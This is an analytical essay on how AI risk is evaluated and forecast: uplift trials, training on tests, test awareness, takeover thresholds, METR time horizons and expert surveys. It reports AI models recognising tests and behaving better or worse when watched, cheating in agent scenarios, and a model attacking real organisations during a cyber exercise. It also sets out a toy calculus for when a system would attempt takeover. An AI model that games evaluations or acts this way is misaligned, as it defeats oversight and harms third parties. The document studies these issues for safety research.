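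In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted harmless tasks resembling stages of work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone.

Nine successes are too few to show much. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. The individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore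 good evidence against a fourfold effect on such tasks with mid-2025 models, but it is compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a doubling.

Both results may be right, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. A prediction of the laboratory result from the written one would have been badly wrong. Steel's method is to look for the stage where the substitute and the target differ, which here is probably the step from having instructions to carrying them out skilfully.

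Even the laboratory trial requires several assumptions about how its results carry over to real attackers and newer models. A determined attacker might work for years, recruit someone with experience or learn to use the models better than a volunteer does. But an attacker would have to work in secret and without the organisers' supplies. A trial like this also takes many months to plan, run and analyse, so developers have nearly always replaced the tested models by the time the results are ready.

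### Training on the test

Most tests of an AI model's behaviour use fictional situations. A model reads, for example, that it is about to be replaced and that it has found compromising information about the engineer responsible. Testers assume that what it does next indicates what it would do in a real situation.

*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, reports experiments on older Claude models that show how training can make a test less representative of a model's wider behaviour. Training a model on cases similar to those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. The test cases had been a sample of the many situations in which the model might misbehave, but after this training they were a sample only of the kind of situation it had been trained on.

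Other training carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. This training differed greatly from the test, so the improvement is better evidence of a general change.

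Interpreting a test score requires knowing what the model trained on. A perfect score may come from a broad change in behaviour or from practice on near-copies of the questions. Developers can tell the difference if they keep some audits entirely separate from training, including from decisions about which training to use. If they repeatedly adjust the training until the model passes an audit, that audit gradually becomes part of the training.

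### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when tested, unlike a mouse's liver, which breaks down poison in the same way whether or not the mouse is in an experiment. The cars' software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would never have exposed this, but researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

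Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn something similar in training without anyone intending it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

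Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure

(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 10.5%

If a later version recognises 96% of tests, the tests will measure a rate of 1.8%. The model will seem almost six times safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

Toxicologists can often correct for the differences between mice and people. If they learn that mice tolerate ten times as much of a chemical as people do, they can divide the safe dose for mice by ten, and they can keep using that correction because mice change little from year to year. A test-aware AI model behaves differently in tests because it recognizes them. A correction that works for one model may be useless for its successor, which may be better at spotting tests.

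Larger tests don't help either. Kaur considers a model that settles on one way of behaving as soon as it infers that it is being tested. All its test results then reflect that one choice, so even thousands of them can't provide more information about the model than the choice does.

Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of this awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

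### Which way test awareness biases the results

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to estimate how often awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. The estimate was 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little about whether the influence made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

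In a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about.

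Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the test substantially improved the results, and telling them a wrong one made the results substantially worse. A model may, for instance, mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and push past a warning that it would respect in real use, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

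*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that fits this pattern. In a single scenario that tempts models to cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence, and peralice calls the results, which took only a couple of days to produce, very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low rates in obvious traps may not carry over to normal work.

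Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to get malicious code into software that other people use.

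*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise to test whether the model behaved badly only because it thought everyone involved was fictional. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the grounds it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

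Newer models behaved better in this exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. More runs of the same exercise can't settle this, because models would behave well in it under either explanation. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, could help. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could also help, because it changes a model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in a prompt that looks like a test. They suggest applying it to other tendencies that test awareness makes hard to measure.

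### The first critical attempt

Even a test that a model couldn't recognise as a test would have to use a model too weak to cause the worst harm, because if a system able to overpower humanity did so, nobody could start again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this makes the problem different in kind from most engineering. Developers have to work out their safety methods on systems that could not take over. The methods must then work the first time on a system that could, and that system will differ from the earlier ones in what it understands and can do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

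Paul Christiano, who used to lead research on aligning language models at OpenAI, agreed in 2022 that the first critical attempt has to succeed. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people can't learn anything useful from earlier experiments and failures. Engineers do land probes on Mars on the first attempt, after testing the parts on Earth. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that its case depends on a sudden jump in ability. If progress is gradual, the last system that can't take over will closely resemble the first one that can.

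Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a critical attempt comes at some point, however slowly ability grows. To see why gradual progress may not be enough, suppose that taking over is worth 1 to a system, failing in the attempt 0, and cooperating 0.5. Cooperating is its best choice as long as its chance of a successful takeover is below 50%. If an upgrade raises that chance from 49% to 51%, its best choice becomes attempting a takeover, although its abilities have barely changed. As with the threshold curve for radiation, data from only one side of the threshold would not reveal this pattern.

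But the calculation assumes a system that judges its chances accurately and never acts early. Real models make mistakes, and companies release many different ones. If a tendency to seize power were common, some models would probably try when they had no hope of succeeding, and people would see the failed attempts. Carlsmith also points out that a critical attempt requires access to money, computers and other systems as well as ability. People can withhold some of that access while they gather evidence.

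The two sides expect different things to happen before the critical point. If weaker systems are a good guide, researchers should be able to predict correctly how the next model will behave, in real use as well as in tests. A training method that removes a fault from one model should keep working on later ones without a redesign, even when those models gain access to more money or more sensitive systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, methods with a good record should sometimes fail abruptly on a slightly stronger model. Investigators should also find models that behaved well only because they expected someone to check.

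Evidence from successes would accumulate slowly. Suppose optimists give a proven method a 90% chance of working on the next model and pessimists give it 70%. Each success multiplies the odds that the optimists are right by about 1.3, and five in a row multiply them by 3.5. A single failure divides them by three. These numbers are invented, but each success is weak evidence because pessimists also expect most methods to work on most weak models.

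The change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 could support either side, if peralice's result holds up. Four days earlier, peralice had written that models often don't stop cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test. A small upgrade then seemed to change that, and this kind of abrupt shift worries Yudkowsky and Soares. But one outsider noticed it within days, in a model that could not have overpowered anyone.

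## Extending trends in what AI systems can do

Some harms become possible only once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, so it would help to know when they will reach it. A trend forecast estimates this date without a theory of why systems improve. The forecaster chooses a measure of ability, fits a curve to past results, and extends the curve to find when it crosses a threshold.

### From a chart to a date

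The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's 50% horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. Length means how long a human expert needs, and the system itself is usually several times faster. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

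Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a 40-hour horizon completes 80% of 10-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

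If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months. Starting from one working week, the rates in circulation give very different futures:

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | Time to reach a working year (50 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35-fold | 40 months |
| 165 days | 100-fold | 31 months |
| 131 days | 330-fold | 24 months |
| 4 months | 512-fold | 23 months |
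| 3.6 months | 1,024-fold | 20 months |

The doubling times of 165 and 131 days both describe progress since 2023. METR (2026) obtained the shorter one in January after switching to a larger set of tasks, which lowered its estimates for versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The change of tasks was enough to triple the three-year forecast.

The current level is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the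 four-month rate, that would move a forecast date by about five months. An error in the growth rate matters more for distant thresholds.

The largest differences come from the shape of the curve. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months. The first three doublings then take 11 months instead of 12, a difference nobody could detect in data this noisy. But over three years, the total growth is a factor of nearly four million instead of 512, and the curve reaches infinity at 40 months, so the pattern cannot last that long.

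METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind. The worry is that AI systems now help to build their successors. In November 2026 METR judged that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that if this speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*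 (2026).

Successive doublings also probably do not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, so whether progress looks exponential or stalled depends on the measure. This is a good reason to distrust statements about the speed of progress in general, but it is less of a problem for forecasts about a particular threshold, such as the first system that can do a week of programming.

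### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Another kind of trend comes from training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan (not the Kaplan who defined risk as a set of triplets) and colleagues showed that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, or compute. The relation was close to a power law:

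loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that each tenfold increase in compute cut a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by about 11%. Such relations, called scaling laws, can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But scaling laws depend on how developers train their models. The 2020 paper advised putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a model a quarter of the size of DeepMind's largest did better when it trained on over four times as much text.

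A model's abilities can rise unevenly even when its loss falls smoothly. If a task takes 50 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61% of the time. Someone who tests only the whole task would see almost no successes at first and then a sharp rise.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities, including multi-digit arithmetic, that were nearly absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that these jumps came largely from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, the same models' scores rose gradually with size.

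Schaeffer's team was right about the arithmetic, but a harm may depend on the all-or-nothing score, since malicious software that is 90% correct may not run. Partial credit helps a forecaster who already knows which ability to watch and how to break it into steps. According to its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI successfully predicted the model's performance on a set of programming problems from the performance of much smaller models. The report also describes a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

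The dispute came back in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The losses he published include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Losses can be matched to abilities in hindsight, but forecasting harm requires knowing beforehand which abilities will appear.

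The loss trend itself also broke. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years, until about 2030. (Mowshowitz notes that the set of test text was small, and that a change in how models split up text may have distorted the older figures.)

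In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replies that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not register what it learns from reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, make the point well:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
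|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anyone watching only the loss would have missed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3, and would have ranked GPT-4.5 first.

### Compute and algorithms

Many forecasts extrapolate the growth in compute, because companies' spending on chips is easier to track than their ideas. Predicting what AI systems will be able to do from such a forecast requires knowing how much ability a given amount of compute produces, which changes as algorithms improve.

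Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the change. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability C, and assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b

where F is the number of operations in training and b is the quality of the algorithms. They found k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

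The estimate depends heavily on k, which differed between the three model families. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. At the central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 216 over three years, and at the top of the range it falls by a factor of 125,000.

The values of F are also uncertain, since companies rarely publish them. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of three but have the older models right, they will attribute 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 units of capability, to compute when it came from better algorithms. That is more than half of what Ho and colleagues estimate algorithms contribute in a year. If outsiders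 overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the error does not affect the trend.

Algorithms spread more easily than data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that proposed international agreements rely on monitoring the largest computers, when other computers may soon provide enough compute for a dangerous model.

### How capability forecasts have turned out

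Most trend forecasts that people have checked were too low. In 2021, forecasters working for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. Ho and colleagues tested their method by drawing a line through the data up to September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year because "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had just arrived.

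METR's first paper can now be checked against later results too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months to about 34. The reported horizon of a working week is closer to the second figure, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Even people who follow the data closely have been too cautious. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and by November the horizon was around Cotra's upper figure. A panel of proven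 forecasters also guessed too low. Anthropic's Mythos model reached their year-end estimate for the 80% horizon in May, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026).

Other forecasts have overestimated progress. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the software industry. Assessments of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI quickly automates its own development, conflict. Mowshowitz considers the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario's task lengths with real work at OpenAI and Google and finds them more than 110 times too long. Both may be right, because they use different measures.

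A forecast can also be conditional. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used trends to put an upper bound on certain risks for the next six months, unless the trend broke dramatically. Claude Mythos Preview appeared about five months later and gained roughly eight points on Anthropic's capability index in two months, as much as earlier models had gained in six. Whether that was a dramatic break depends on the analysis. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, and by 4.3 if it starts at the next model, Opus 4.6. When Ho and colleagues tested their own method for detecting a doubling in speed on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected a doubling 38% of the time.

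Some forecasts are never verified. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need. The forecast served its purpose by giving the company time to prepare. But nobody established whether the model needed the safeguards, so the May decision does not prove that the February forecast was correct.

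### The steps from capability to harm

A rising time horizon is evidence about tasks that have clear instructions and that a computer can mark, but real work is often different. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, an automatic test. METR's latest update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new evaluations designed by models useful.

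OpenAI's own data are consistent with this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours in real research, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

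Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of real requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. In METR's formula with β = 1, this makes the 80% horizon four times shorter, which would still leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

How reliable a system has to be depends on the harm. METR ran GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, several times on each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Where results vary between attempts, an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts will produce at least one success 99% of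 the time. An AI system trying to escape notice may need every action to go right. If each action independently has a 99% chance of going right, all of a hundred actions will do so only 37% of the time. The 50% horizon can therefore understate the danger from the attacker and overstate the danger from the system trying to escape notice.

A system that can reliably do a harmful task in the real world won't do it unless someone asks it to or it tends to do so unprompted. It also needs an opportunity, such as access to a network or laboratory equipment. METR gives each system it tests an instruction, the tools and permission to proceed, so a chart of time horizons would look the same whether no criminals had access to the systems or thousands did. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks connect benchmark scores to the number of attackers, but they use experts' estimates rather than an observed trend.

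The damage also depends on how defenders respond. Suppose attackers use AI to find three times as many software flaws, and defenders use it to cut the time they take to repair each one from 60 days to 20. The total time that flaws stay open is unchanged. If defenders only get the repair time down to 40 days, the total doubles. Either outcome could follow from the same rise in AI ability, and a hospital that can't install updates may do worse than average in both cases.

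So the trend supports the first step, from today's performance on well-defined tasks to the performance of systems some months from now. It can still rule out a harm for six months if the harm requires an ability that systems will almost certainly lack during that time, because the later steps then don't matter. METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The trend can't show that a harm will occur, because a system that has the ability may never cause the harm. As time horizons pass a working week, fewer harms require abilities that systems lack, and a developer who wants to show that a model is safe has to rely more on intent, opportunity and defences, for which nobody has a comparable trend line.

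## Expert judgement and forecasting

When there is no trend line to extend, people often ask experts for an estimate. Experts' estimates about AI differ widely. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a disaster.) But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on its panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill even a tenth of humanity by 2030, and 2% by 2050.

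### Structured ways of asking

In an open discussion, experts may defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Each expert answers anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. This clears up misunderstandings about the question, so the differences that remain are more likely to be real disagreements. SaferAI used a version of the method for its model of ransomware attacks. However, experts may still drift towards the majority, and the procedure does not check their answers against real-world evidence.

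The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method with such a check in 1991. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they give a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. A perfectly calibrated expert's ranges should miss the truth on about 2 of 20 questions. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. If the errors are evenly split between too high and too low, an expert whose ranges miss 6 times out of 20 scores about 0.10, and one whose ranges miss 10 times scores about 0.00014.

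Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't gain by giving ranges so wide that they are sure to contain the true value. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets over 700 times as much weight as the second.

Seed questions, whose answers are already known, have to resemble the question the experts are being asked to judge. A volcanologist's answers about past eruptions are a fair test of their judgement about the next one, but nobody can write 20 seed questions about AI systems wiping out a species.

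### Combining the answers

Suppose one expert puts a risk at 10% and another at 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

√(0.10/0.90 × 0.0001/0.9999) ≈ 0.0033

That corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%, so the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of 15.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two experts is exactly right and each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are making noisy guesses at the same quantity and are as likely to be 30 times too high as 30 times too low. Each method is sensitive to a different kind of extreme opinion. If the second expert says one in a trillion instead, the arithmetic mean is still 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to about 1 in 3 million, and it would fall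 to zero if any expert answered zero.

With a larger panel, many researchers report the median. If five experts answer one in a million, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1%, the arithmetic mean is 7.2% and the geometric method gives 0.3%. Anyone comparing two surveys therefore needs to know how the answers in each were combined.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to get careful estimates ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away.

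Rose Hadshar describes a four-stage process in an account written with the institute. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with participants of the same type, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for writing persuasive arguments.

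The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave more than 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds after months of argument, even among the most active and despite the money on offer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, comment that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially. It makes more sense if they looked for support for what they already believed, since no right answer would emerge to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts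 but ordinary short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

The format may also have contributed. Participants later recalled reading hastily written notes from anonymous teammates and waiting more than a week for replies. One participant had forgotten the details by the time a reply came. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

It is also unclear how well the experts represent their fields. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that both their general outlook and their knowledge of each subject influenced their answers.

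The wording of a question can affect the estimate more than who answers it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes the institute's survey of college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. An institute employee thought that the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed because they were more used to probabilities or had settled views. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

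### Who predicted AI progress well?

The tournament also included questions that time would answer. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares with the forecasts. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

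| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in general would raise all four. If they had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would have, but the actual evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker.

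Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where the experts' forecasts were further off. In 2024, plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts' better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

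Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

The most important result for judging extinction risk is that forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the long term. Waiting for more results may not help much, because the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators, and events that both sides expect can't show which side is right about what happens later.

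More recent comparisons mostly show that forecasters still underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast from over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that was more accurate on mathematics. Its median forecast for the best score on a very hard set of problems was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The same survey underestimated progress in hacking by 20 percentage points.

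The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts and superforecasters regularly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. Superforecasters should therefore not be treated as permanently slow to recognise AI progress.

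### The meaning of "catastrophe"

The largest recent Delphi study of AI risks gives much higher figures than the tournament. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm the risk might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

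The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic and cost-effective safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

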